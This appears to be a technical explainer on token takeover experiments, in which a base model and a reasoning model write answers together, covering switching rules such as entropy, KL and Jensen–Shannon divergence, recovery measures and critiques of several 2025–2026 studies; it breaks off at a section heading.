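# Token takeover experiments: tracing the gains of reasoning models to individual tokens

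## What is being compared, and what question do the experiments ask?

A token takeover experiment tests which parts of a reasoning model's text account for its advantage. Two language models write one answer together. One writes nearly all of it, the other writes a token (a word or part of a word) at selected places, and the experimenter counts how many of the joint answers are correct. The two models are usually related. One is a *base model*, which has been pretrained on a large body of text but has not yet had any training aimed at reasoning. The other is a *reasoning model*, which developers have trained further to solve problems by writing out long reasoning before the answer. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

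The experiments address a dispute about what the further training does. It may give the model abilities that the base model lacked, or the base model may already have been able to produce the good solutions, but only rarely, and training makes them common. A higher test score is consistent with both explanations, so some researchers have examined individual tokens instead.

### How a model writes

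Language models handle text in *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far (the question plus any part of the answer already written), the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are the *next-token distribution*. The next token can be chosen by *sampling*, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, or by *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and a temperature of zero gives greedy decoding. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, often for thousands of tokens.

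For a given model, each new distribution depends only on the text before it. Changing one token therefore changes the input to every later step. Nothing in the text shows where a token came from, so a model continues from another model's token exactly as it would from its own.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the current British head of state and might begin by writing the year. It will then answer Queen Elizabeth if the token is "2021" and King Charles if it is "2024". To find such forks in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Bigelow and colleagues went back to each token of an answer, substituted the likely alternatives and let the model finish many times. For one trivia question, the most common answer was the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations gave the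 wrong one, Mia Sara.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) measures the same effect in mathematics. For one problem, it estimates GPT-4o's chance of reaching the right answer after each token, using 529 fresh completions per position, and marks as "pivotal" every token that changed this chance by 0.2 or more. The chance started at 0.31. Sampling the token "negative" made success likely, although "product" was about twice as probable at that point. Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In another example, the model could multiply both sides of an equation by the denominators one at a time or cross-multiply directly. Both methods are valid, but this model reached the right answer more often when it cross-multiplied.

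### Entropy

At many positions there is hardly anything to choose. After "Queen Eliza" the next token is all but settled, while after "Let us" dozens of continuations are reasonable. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Multiply each token's probability by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log p

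Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.11 when one token has 98% and two others have 1% each, 0.69 for an even split between two tokens, and 1.39 for an even split among four.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how common open positions are in more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. About half the tokens came from distributions with an entropy below 0.01, which requires roughly 99.9% of the probability to be on a single token. Only a fifth came from distributions with an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a fair coin toss. Wang and colleagues call the tokens at these high-entropy positions forking tokens.

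Entropy is a property of a position in a text, not of a word, so "the" can be almost certain in one sentence and barely more likely than the alternatives in the next. The choice of token at a high-entropy position may not matter much, since a model can split its probability evenly between two synonyms that lead to the same result.

### Two ways to make a reasoning model

The first way is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which is training on answers that a program can mark right or wrong. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and, separately, answers that kept to a set format. Training then raised the probability of the tokens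 in answers that scored above the group's average and lowered it for the rest. The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

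The model is shown no worked solutions in this procedure and learns only from text it has written itself. This raises the suspicion that RLVR can only make the model produce more often the solutions it could already find. That isn't proven, because the model changes during training, and a solution that was out of reach in the first week may appear among the 16 answers later.

The model's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose a base model solves each of a test's two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is about 96%. If training produces a model that always solves the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50%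 but pass@64 falls to 50%.

Something like this happens in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics and ran similar before-and-after comparisons on code and visual problems. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models matched and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. It is debatable whether one success in a hundred or so attempts shows that a model "could already reach" a solution, particularly in mathematics, where a bad derivation sometimes gives the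 right number.

The second way is *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate text or token probabilities produced by another model, its teacher. DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, as the teacher for several smaller models. For the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it used about 800,000 training samples curated with R1, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models in two steps, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The students were first trained to imitate answers from larger models. They then generated their own answers, and training moved their next-token distributions closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

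The difference matters because a distilled model has learned from text that its own base model did not write. When Yue and colleagues ran the same test on a distilled model, its pass@k stayed well above its base model's at every k tested. They take this as a sign that the teacher had passed on reasoning patterns the student lacked.

A takeover result means different things for different pairs of models. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) pairs Qwen2.5-32B with versions of the same model after RLVR, so any difference between them comes from that training. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-8B, which is about thirteen times larger and was itself distilled from a much larger model. A token from Qwen3-8B may reflect reasoning training, the greater knowledge of a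 larger model, or what Qwen3-8B learned from its teacher. If such tokens help the small model, that alone is little evidence about what RLVR does to a model.

### A large gain and a small difference

The Qwen Pilot Team took answers written by two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and, at every position, compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's after the same text. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a cautious recipe, and the other with DAPO, a looser one.

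| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Positions where its distribution is nearly the same as the base model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | about 8% | – |
| After SimpleRL | about 25% | more than 98% |
| After DAPO | about 45% | more than 83% |

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers that base models had generated by greedy decoding. Across four pairs of models, the most probable token differed between the base model and its RLVR-trained version at only about 1% to 4% of positions.

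Two models can agree on the most likely token at almost every position and still score very differently, partly because even rare disagreements can lead to very different answers. Suppose they agree at 98% of positions, independently from one position to the next. In an answer of 1,000 tokens they will disagree about 20 times, and the chance that they never disagree is about two in a billion. Once their answers diverge, each model is continuing a different text.

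The arithmetic doesn't show whether the disagreements matter. They could be cosmetic, with one model opening with "Okay" and the other with "First", while the gain comes from somewhere else, such as slight changes in probability spread over thousands of positions. Or those 20 tokens could be where one model starts on a workable method and the other doesn't. In a plain-language summary of their paper, the Qwen Pilot Team compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, with next-token distributions as the planks. To find out which of the changed distributions matter, someone has to swap them and see what happens, because counting them isn't enough.

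In a *takeover*, a second model writes one token of the first model's answer, and then the first model resumes. For example, when asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 2 or of 5, a base model might write, "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, so the count is 70." Suppose the reasoning model writes the token after the comma, choosing "but" instead of "so", and the base model continues: "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, **but** 10 numbers are in both lists, so the count is 60." This answer is correct, and the base model wrote all of it except "but", including the correction for double counting. The base model can also write a few tokens of the reasoning model's answer, to test whether they make it wrong. Several studies from 2026 report that a handful of such swaps moves most of the gain, which is some reason to attribute the gain to those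 tokens.

### Earlier reasons for mixing two models

Researchers first had two models write one text to generate it faster, before the technique was used to study reasoning. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, had a small, fast model draft several tokens ahead while a large model checked the whole draft in one pass. A drafted token is kept if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the small one did. Otherwise it is kept with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a token with probability 0.6 from the small model and 0.3 from the large one is kept half the time. A rejected token is replaced by one drawn from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the small one did. This rule guarantees that the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own, and generation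 was two to three times faster in their tests. The rule wouldn't suit a takeover experiment, because the mixture could never score differently from the large model.

Kim and colleagues gave it up a few months later in *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder* (2023). Their small model generates the text by default, and the large model generates the next token whenever the small model's top probability drops below a threshold. The large model can also undo earlier tokens if it assigns them too low a probability. Before building the system, they ran an idealised test on translation and summarisation, with both models running at every step. A model about a tenth of the size performed about as well as the large one if the large one replaced roughly 20% of its inaccurate predictions. This test already has the form of a takeover run, though the aim was still to save time.

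A second line of work came from research on chatbots. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied what turns a base model into an assistant. They had a chat-tuned model answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding and looked up how the base model ranked each token after the same text. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and tended to agree on the tokens that stated facts. The researchers framed the analysis by asking what would happen if one switched to the base model for the next token. The rankings measured how far apart the two models were at each point, but not how a switch would change the rest of the answer.

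*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) did make the switch. A large base model wrote the text, and a small chat-tuned model inserted one word whenever the large model's top probability fell below a threshold. About 10% of the output came from the small model. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, the large base model alone scored 6.7% and the small chat-tuned model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. Some of this gain may not reflect greater skill at the task, because a base model with no examples in its prompt often fails only by not answering in the expected way, and an inserted "So, let's" can fix that.

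Fei and colleagues wanted a substitute for tuning large models that takes less computation. The Qwen Pilot Team acknowledge that Big Little Decoder is similar to their own method, but the two models their method mixes are the same size, and both have to run at every position to find out where they differ. This takes more computation than running either model alone, which is acceptable when the aim is to find out which tokens the gain depends on.

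## How does a token takeover run work?

A takeover run builds an answer one token at a time, like ordinary generation, but with two models loaded. The *primary model* writes by default. The *intervening model* writes only where a test, called the *switching rule*, selects it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, describe a loop of four steps, and the other studies use much the same one:

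1. Both models read the question and all of the answer so far, and each computes its next-token distribution.
2. The switching rule picks the model that writes next, usually by comparing the two distributions.
3. That model chooses one token.
4. The token joins the text that both models read, and the loop starts again.

The run ends when either model writes the end-of-answer token or the text reaches a length limit. Two takeovers can occur in a row only if the rule selects the intervening model at both positions.

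*Sparse but Critical* gives the formula for the mixture. For any token x, the probability that it comes next is

p_mix(x) = (1 − S) · p_primary(x) + S · p_intervening(x)

Both probabilities on the right depend on the text so far, and so does S. Because S is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose the primary model gives "so" a probability of 80% and the intervening model gives it 10%. The mixture gives it either 80% or 10%, depending on S, and never the average of 45%. Each token comes from one model's unaltered distribution, so the experimenter can tell which model produced it.

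Some experiments use a variant of this procedure. Zhang and colleagues write the reasoning model's most likely token, without sampling, wherever the two models' most likely tokens differ, and sample from the base model elsewhere. In a second paper by the Qwen Pilot Team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the base model draws a token first, and a draw from the reasoning model replaces it if it fails a test. One of the paper's tests depends on the drawn token itself, rejecting it if training made it much less likely, so the formula above no longer applies. Suppose the base model gives "so" 70% and "but" 30%, the reasoning model gives them 20% and 80%, and the test rejects only "so". Then "but" appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is higher than under either model.

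### Forward and reverse runs

In a *forward* run, the base model is primary and the reasoning model intervenes. This tests whether a few of the reasoning model's tokens are enough to raise the base model's accuracy. In a *reverse* run, the roles are swapped, which tests whether the reasoning model still does well when the base model writes those few tokens instead.

In this invented example, the question is how many posts a straight 10-metre fence has if there is a post every 2 metres, including one at each end. The right answer is 6, since five gaps need six posts. Bold marks the tokens that the intervening model wrote, and "same" marks a takeover where the primary model would have written the same token anyway.

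| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | The | fence | needs | 5 | posts | , | 2 | apart |
| Reasoning model alone | The | fence | has | 5 | gaps | , | hence | 6 |
| Forward run | **The** (same) | fence | **has** | 5 | gaps | and | **6** (same) | posts |
| Reverse run | **The** (same) | fence | **needs** | **5** | posts | for | 5 | gaps |

In the forward run, the reasoning model writes three of the eight tokens, but only "has" makes a difference. After "The fence needs", the base model writes a number immediately, whereas after "The fence has", it counts the gaps first and gets the number of posts right. The reasoning model also writes the answer, "6", but by then the base model would have written "6" too.

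In the reverse run, the base model also writes three tokens, two of which differ from what the reasoning model would have written. It writes "needs" instead of "has", and then "5" instead of "6". The reasoning model then finishes the sentence to fit the wrong number.

### Capped runs

The Qwen Pilot Team also run the loop with a cap of k takeovers. After the k-th, the switch stays at 0 and the primary model finishes the answer alone, even if later positions would have triggered the rule.

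In the fence example, a forward run with a cap of one uses its only takeover on "The" and ends with the base model's wrong answer. With a cap of two, the second takeover supplies "has", and the base model then reaches the correct answer of 6 posts without further help. A reverse run with a cap of two produces "The fence needs 6 posts for 5 gaps", which is also correct because the reasoning model still reaches the right answer after "needs". In the reverse run, the third takeover makes the answer wrong.

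An uncapped run can't distinguish these cases. The rule keeps removing every large difference between the two models until the answer ends, so the mixed text must stay fairly close to what the intervening model would have written alone (*Sparse but Critical* proves a bound on how far it can stray). A capped run tests the less obvious question of whether the primary model can make use of a changed beginning without further corrections.

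The team get the results for different caps from one continuing run. When the run reaches a given number of takeovers, they let the primary model finish a copy of the text, grade the copy, and then resume the mixed run where they paused it. This saves a lot of computation, but neighbouring points on the resulting curves are not independent measurements, because the answers for a cap of 10 and a cap of 20 share everything up to the tenth takeover. A cap also always keeps the earliest takeovers, so if ten of them raise accuracy, that doesn't show that they were at the ten most useful positions in the answer.

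### What the intervening model sees, and what it hands over

At each step, the intervening model reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the other model's tokens. In a forward run, the reasoning model might never have produced most of the text it reads, and its next-token distribution depends on that text.

The reasoning model passes only the token it writes to the base model. While reading, a language model computes long lists of numbers for each token, called *hidden states*, which carry whatever it has worked out about the problem. Shen and colleagues stress that their method leaves the hidden states unchanged. When the reasoning model writes "has", the base model receives that word and computes its own hidden states for it. If the reasoning model had already worked out that there are six posts, the base model has to work that out again.

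Takeover results are informative because the base model uses its own weights to continue from each inserted token. But the intervening model can pass on more information than a single token holds, since it reads the problem afresh at every position and can insert another token whenever the rule triggers. Over a few hundred takeovers, it could supply a good part of a solution.

### Takeover rate and effective swaps

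The *takeover rate* is the share of an answer's tokens that the intervening model wrote. For a set of answers, researchers can average the individual rates or calculate one rate over all the tokens combined. Suppose one answer has 10 takeovers in 100 tokens and another has 18 in 900. The average of the two rates, 10% and 2%, is 6%, but the intervening model wrote only 28 of the 1,000 tokens, or 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues report 4.5% by the first method and 4.0% by the second for the same runs. The second figure is lower because longer answers had somewhat lower rates.

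A rate also doesn't show the absolute number of tokens. The mixed answers in that study averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own answers, so a rate of 4.0% comes to about 250 tokens per answer.

Many takeovers change nothing, like "The" in the fence example. An *effective swap* is a takeover in which the token written differs from the one the primary model would have written. *Sparse but Critical* gives both counts for Qwen2.5-32B and its two RLVR-trained versions on AIME 2024. The numbers are averages per answer, at the point where the mixed runs had roughly reached the intervening model's accuracy:

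| Run | Takeovers | Effective swaps |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, forward | 75 | 38 |
| SimpleRL, reverse | 51 | 29 |
| DAPO, forward | 410 | 280 |
| DAPO, reverse | 258 | 173 |

Between a third and a half of the takeovers did not change the text, so it matters whether a reported figure covers all takeovers or only the effective swaps, which did change it. In the forward run with SimpleRL, the intervening model wrote 7.6% of the tokens, but effective swaps made up only 3.9%.

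When the models sample their tokens, some effective swaps happen by chance. Two models that both split their probability evenly between "so" and "thus" will draw different words half the time, even though their probabilities are the same. Akgül and colleagues avoid this by using greedy decoding and replacing the base model's token only where the two models' top choices differ, so every takeover in their runs is an effective swap.

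A different token doesn't always change the text, because a vocabulary can encode the same characters in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model alone had failed in all 16 attempts. The reasoning model wrote 9,472 of the tokens in these answers, and 373 of those changed only the encoding.

### Recovery

*Recovery* is the share of an accuracy gap that the takeovers close:

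recovery = (mixed run − base model) / (reference model − base model)

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gets 10.00% of AIME answers right, its RLVR-trained version gets 19.32% and the mixed run gets 18.44%. The takeovers close 8.44 points of the 9.32-point gap, a recovery of 90.5% (calculated from unrounded scores). Recovery can exceed 100%, as it did on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, where the mixed run scored slightly higher than the trained model. In a reverse run, the models swap roles and the same fraction measures how much of the trained model's advantage the takeovers destroy.

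Recovery is a ratio of two differences, so it is less precise than it looks. Zhang and colleagues recomputed it on 10,000 random resamples of their 120 problems, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 77.0% to 108.6%. The data are therefore compatible with recovering all of the gain or just over three quarters of it.

The choice of reference model can matter more than this. Shen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B intervene in text by the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, but they measure recovery against the reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker model than the one supplying the tokens. They also measure it on pass@8 rather than pass@1. Their scores, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, allow the other calculations too:

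| Takeover rate | Measure | Recovery against the 0.6B reasoning model | Recovery against the 8B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4% | pass@1 | 53% | 25% |
| about 4% | pass@8 | 91% | 50% |
| about 13% | pass@1 | 130% | 61% |
| about 13% | pass@8 | 157% | 86% |

The main results table lists 91% recovery for the smaller budget, while the strictest of the four calculations gives 25% for the same answers. Both figures are correct. The 91% means that a tiny model, with a little help from a model thirteen times its size, nearly matched its own reasoning-trained counterpart on pass@8. It does not mean that 4% of the tokens account for 91% of what Qwen3-8B can do.

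The paper also reports a figure of 91% for a pair of models based on Llama-3.1-8B, with a takeover rate of about 20%. This figure uses the intervening model itself as the reference, so it measures something different from the first 91% and does not replicate it.

Pass@8 gives higher figures at the small budget because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. If takeovers raise a problem from never solved to solved once in eight attempts, that problem contributes 12.5 points to pass@1 and 100 to pass@8. With more attempts, the recovery ratio can become meaningless, leaving only the raw scores to compare. In a larger run by Zhang and colleagues, recovery is 92% on pass@1 and 127% on pass@16. On pass@256, the base model scores 61.64% and its trained version 61.40%, so there is no gain to recover. The mixed run scores 67.50%, and the formula gives about −2,400%.

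### Practical conditions

The two models need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because the rule compares their probabilities for each token in the vocabulary and each model must accept the other's tokens as input. A base model and the reasoning model trained from it normally share a tokenizer. So do models of different sizes in the same family, which lets Shen and colleagues pair Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-8B.

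Running both models at every position takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues needed more than 7 GPU-hours to produce 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME, and about 1,000 GPU-hours for 256 answers to each of 120 problems. Systems that hand over tokens to save money therefore can't run both models throughout. In *FutureBridge* (2026), a small model writes most of the text and a large one runs only on demand. When called, the large model proposes candidates for the next token, a separately trained ranker chooses among these and the small model's own, and the small model resumes after that single token.

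Sampling settings differ between studies. Most use *top-p* truncation, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

| Study | Temperature | Top-p | Length limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | 1 | 0.7 | 8,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.95 | 16,384 |
| Zhang and colleagues (base model's tokens) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 8,192 |

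Truncation can affect where takeovers happen as well as what the models write. The Qwen Pilot Team compare the two distributions after truncation, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. Suppose the base model gives "so" 69% and "but" 31%, while the reasoning model gives them 71% and 29%. The distance is about 0.0002. With p = 0.7, the base model keeps both words but the reasoning model keeps only "so", which raises the distance to 0.12. The threshold in the team's forward run with SimpleRL is 0.03, so the rule would trigger a takeover even though the two models nearly agree. The team checked that most positions still show almost no difference without truncation, but that check doesn't measure how many of their takeovers truncation alone triggered.

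The length limit matters because takeovers can make answers much longer, and an answer cut off before it states a result counts as wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so some were probably cut off. A higher limit could raise the trained model's score, the mixed run's score or both, and recovery would change with them.

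## How are the positions for takeover chosen?

Most switching rules compute a score at every position and let the intervening model write when the score passes a threshold. The studies differ mainly in which score they use. A poor score makes the gain look spread over more tokens than it is, because the experimenter has to replace many tokens to catch the few that matter. A finding about "the positions where the two models disagree" holds only for the measure of disagreement used to pick them.

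### Six scores

In the formulas below, b(x) is the probability the base model gives token x, and r(x) is the probability the reasoning model gives it after the same text. The sums run over the whole vocabulary, and the logarithms are natural.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Base entropy | H = −Σ b(x) log b(x) |
| Cross-entropy | CE = −Σ b(x) log r(x) |
| Reverse KL divergence | KL = Σ b(x) log [b(x) / r(x)] |
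| Jensen–Shannon divergence | JS = ½ Σ b(x) log [b(x) / m(x)] + ½ Σ r(x) log [r(x) / m(x)], where m(x) is the average of b(x) and r(x) |
| Different top tokens | yes, if the x with the highest b(x) is not the x with the highest r(x) |
| Signed change in log-probability | Δ(x) = log r(x) − log b(x), for the token x that the base model has just drawn |

Base entropy measures only how spread out the base model's next-token probabilities are. Computing it doesn't require the reasoning model, which need not run until the rule selects a position for takeover.

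Cross-entropy and reverse KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence are both averages over possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Cross-entropy averages −log r(x), which is large when the reasoning model gives token x a low probability. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the base model's probability to the reasoning model's, so it is zero when the distributions are identical. It is called "reverse" because forward KL is weighted by the reasoning model's probabilities instead.

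Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. *Sparse but Critical* uses it for three reasons: its value is the same whichever model comes first, it can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), and it stays finite when one model gives a token no probability. Top-p truncation makes zero probabilities common in these experiments. Suppose the base model gives "so" 55% and "but" 45%, and the reasoning model gives them 10% and 90%. With p = 0.7, the reasoning model keeps only "but". Reverse KL is then infinite, while Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.24.

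The team set its threshold separately for each pair of models, each test and each direction. For Qwen2.5-32B the thresholds range from 0.03 to 0.1, but for forward runs with Mistral-Small-24B the threshold is 0.002. Rates of "high-disagreement" tokens are therefore hard to compare across runs.

Akgül and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the top-token test, which has no threshold to set. Unlike the other scores, the signed change Δ belongs to a token rather than a position, and it is negative if training made the token less likely. A rule that replaces every token whose Δ is below −0.5 replaces tokens that the reasoning model gives less than about 61% of the base model's probability.

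### Three example positions

These invented positions have only two possible tokens each:

| | Uncertain, agreeing | Uncertain, disagreeing | Confident, disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | "so" 55%, "thus" 45% | "so" 55%, "but" 45% | "so" 98%, "but" 2% |
| Reasoning model | "so" 52%, "thus" 48% | "so" 10%, "but" 90% | "so" 10%, "but" 90% |
| Base entropy | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.098 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.690 | 1.314 | 2.259 |
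| Reverse KL | 0.002 | 0.626 | 2.161 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0005 | 0.124 | 0.478 |
| Different top tokens | no | yes | yes |
| Δ if the base model drew "so" | −0.06 | −1.70 | −2.28 |
| Δ if it drew the other word | +0.06 | +0.69 | +3.81 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish between the two uncertain positions, and it is lowest at the position where a takeover would change the text most often. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence rank the three positions in the expected order.

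The top-token test also gets these three right, but small changes to the numbers would make it fail. If the reasoning model gave "so" 49% and "thus" 51% at the agreeing position, the top tokens would differ even though the distributions would be almost the same. Conversely, if it lowered "so" from 98% to 55% at the confident position, the top token would stay the same even though "but" had become more than twenty times as likely. Cases like the second are common. *Sparse but Critical* finds that where the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds 0.1, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token about 30% of the time.

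### Why cross-entropy overlaps with entropy

Cross-entropy gives 0.690 to a position where the two models agree almost perfectly. The reason is visible if one adds and subtracts the same term in its formula:

−Σ b(x) log r(x) = −Σ b(x) log b(x) + Σ b(x) log [b(x) / r(x)]

The right-hand side is base entropy plus reverse KL (in the table, for example, 0.688 + 0.626 = 1.314). Cross-entropy is therefore high wherever the base model is uncertain, whether or not the reasoning model disagrees with it. It can even be higher where the models agree than where they disagree. If the base model gives "so" 98% and the reasoning model gives it 80%, cross-entropy is only 0.25, compared with 0.69 at the position where the models agree, even though reverse KL is 0.15 here and 0.002 there.

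Shen and colleagues state this identity but use cross-entropy as their main measure of disagreement. They rank the tokens of base-model answers by cross-entropy and by base entropy, and find that the tops of the two lists overlap strongly. They conclude that the models disagree where the base model is uncertain. But part of that overlap follows from the identity. If the two models were identical, reverse KL would be zero everywhere, so the two rankings would be the same even though the models never disagreed. Comparing entropy with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence would test the claim better.

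### From a score to a decision

Shen and colleagues set their threshold in advance. They had the base model answer 500 prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, and computed the cross-entropy at every token. They chose the threshold so that 3% of these scores exceed it, or 5% in a second setting. They used the same threshold on all their tests, including competition problems.

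A takeover also requires the current score to exceed the average score of the previous 64 tokens multiplied by a fixed factor. This stops the rule from triggering repeatedly in a passage where all the scores are high.

The paper defines the factor as the average of the top 3% (or 5%) of scores divided by the average of all scores, but the values it lists don't fit this definition. For each test set, the listed factors equal the threshold divided by a constant, which is probably the overall average. For GSM8K, the constant is 0.15. The 3% setting has a threshold of 0.467 and a factor of 3.114, and the 5% setting has 0.239 and 1.591. If the runs used these values, the local test for GSM8K raises the threshold in proportion to the recent average when that average is above 0.15, and otherwise has no effect.

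Suppose the last 64 scores average 0.15. With the 3% setting, the current score then has to exceed 0.467 to trigger a takeover. All three example positions do, including the one where the models agree (0.690). If the last 64 scores average 0.30, the threshold rises to 0.93, and only the two positions where the models disagree (1.314 and 2.259) trigger a takeover.

The takeover rates in the actual runs were about 4% and 13%, not 3% and 5%. The local test can't explain the excess, since it only removes takeovers. One likely reason is that GSM8K is an easy set with lower scores. When Shen and colleagues recomputed the 3% threshold on each of their six test sets, GSM8K gave the lowest value, 0.467, and AIME 2025 the highest, 1.306. They call the thresholds stable because the values stay within the same order of magnitude, but a nearly threefold difference matters when the aim is to control how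 many tokens the reasoning model writes. Another likely reason is that the calibration used only base-model text, while in a run the models also read text that the reasoning model has influenced.

### Which trigger works best?

Shen and colleagues repeated the procedure with reverse KL and with base entropy in place of cross-entropy, calibrating each in the same way. In all these runs Qwen3-8B intervenes in text by Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

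| Trigger | Takeover rate | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model alone) | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Opening of the answer only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Reverse KL | 8% | 55.4% | 74.6% |
| Reverse KL | 17% | 65.4% | 79.8% |
| Base entropy | 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| Base entropy | 20% | 71.3% | 86.4% |
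| Qwen3-8B alone | – | 78.1% | 87.3% |

The choice of positions matters. Replacing 4% of tokens, chosen by cross-entropy, works better than replacing 25% at random. It also works better than having the reasoning model write the opening, up to a quarter of the length of its own answer, and the base model write the rest. So the gain doesn't come simply from having a stronger model write some of the text, or the beginning of it.

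More surprisingly, the simplest trigger, base entropy, does best. At the same takeover rate of 8%, it scores 10.4 points higher than reverse KL on pass@1 and 12.6 points higher on pass@8. Entropy at 8% even does slightly better than reverse KL at 17%. Shen and colleagues present entropy as a substitute that takes less compute than their main method, since it calls the large model at only about 8% of the steps, but they don't explain why it performs better. A difference this large is probably not luck, although the six benchmarks contain only 400 problems and the two AIME sets, with 30 problems each, make up a third of the average.

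Several explanations are possible, and none has been tested. The most obvious is that the two models differ in style. Cross-entropy and reverse KL are highest where both models confidently predict different words. Qwen3-8B was trained to write long, conversational reasoning with words like "Okay", "Hmm" and "Wait", while the small base model writes more like a textbook. Some of the largest disagreements may therefore be about tone. Selecting by entropy skips these positions and picks ones where the base model is uncertain. But a "Wait" from the reasoning model often makes the base model check its work, so a difference in tone may be useful.

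The size of the intervening model may matter too. Qwen3-8B is so much larger than the model it helps that it probably picks a better token at almost any position where the small model's entropy is high. Choosing positions by entropy would then waste few takeovers, because the two models would rarely agree at those positions.

The local test could also be the cause. Cross-entropy and reverse KL have no upper limit, and a single score of 9.6 raises the average for the next 64 tokens by 0.15. With the GSM8K values, this doubles the threshold if the average was 0.15 before. Entropy rarely comes near 9.6, so its spikes would block takeovers less often. A run without the 64-token comparison would settle this, but Shen and colleagues report none.

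Finally, if the entropy-triggered answers were longer, Qwen3-8B wrote more tokens per answer than the equal takeover rates suggest.

In the same paper, cross-entropy predicts wrong answers better than entropy does, even though it is worse for choosing where to take over. Shen and colleagues scored each base-model answer by averaging its 100 highest scores. They then measured the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing. Cross-entropy reached 0.773 on MATH500 and 0.851 on GSM8K, compared with 0.718 and 0.817 for entropy. This may be because the two models' predictions differ at many tokens after the base model makes a mistake. Those differences would help identify a wrong answer, but not the token whose replacement would have prevented it.

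### Replacing only what training made less likely

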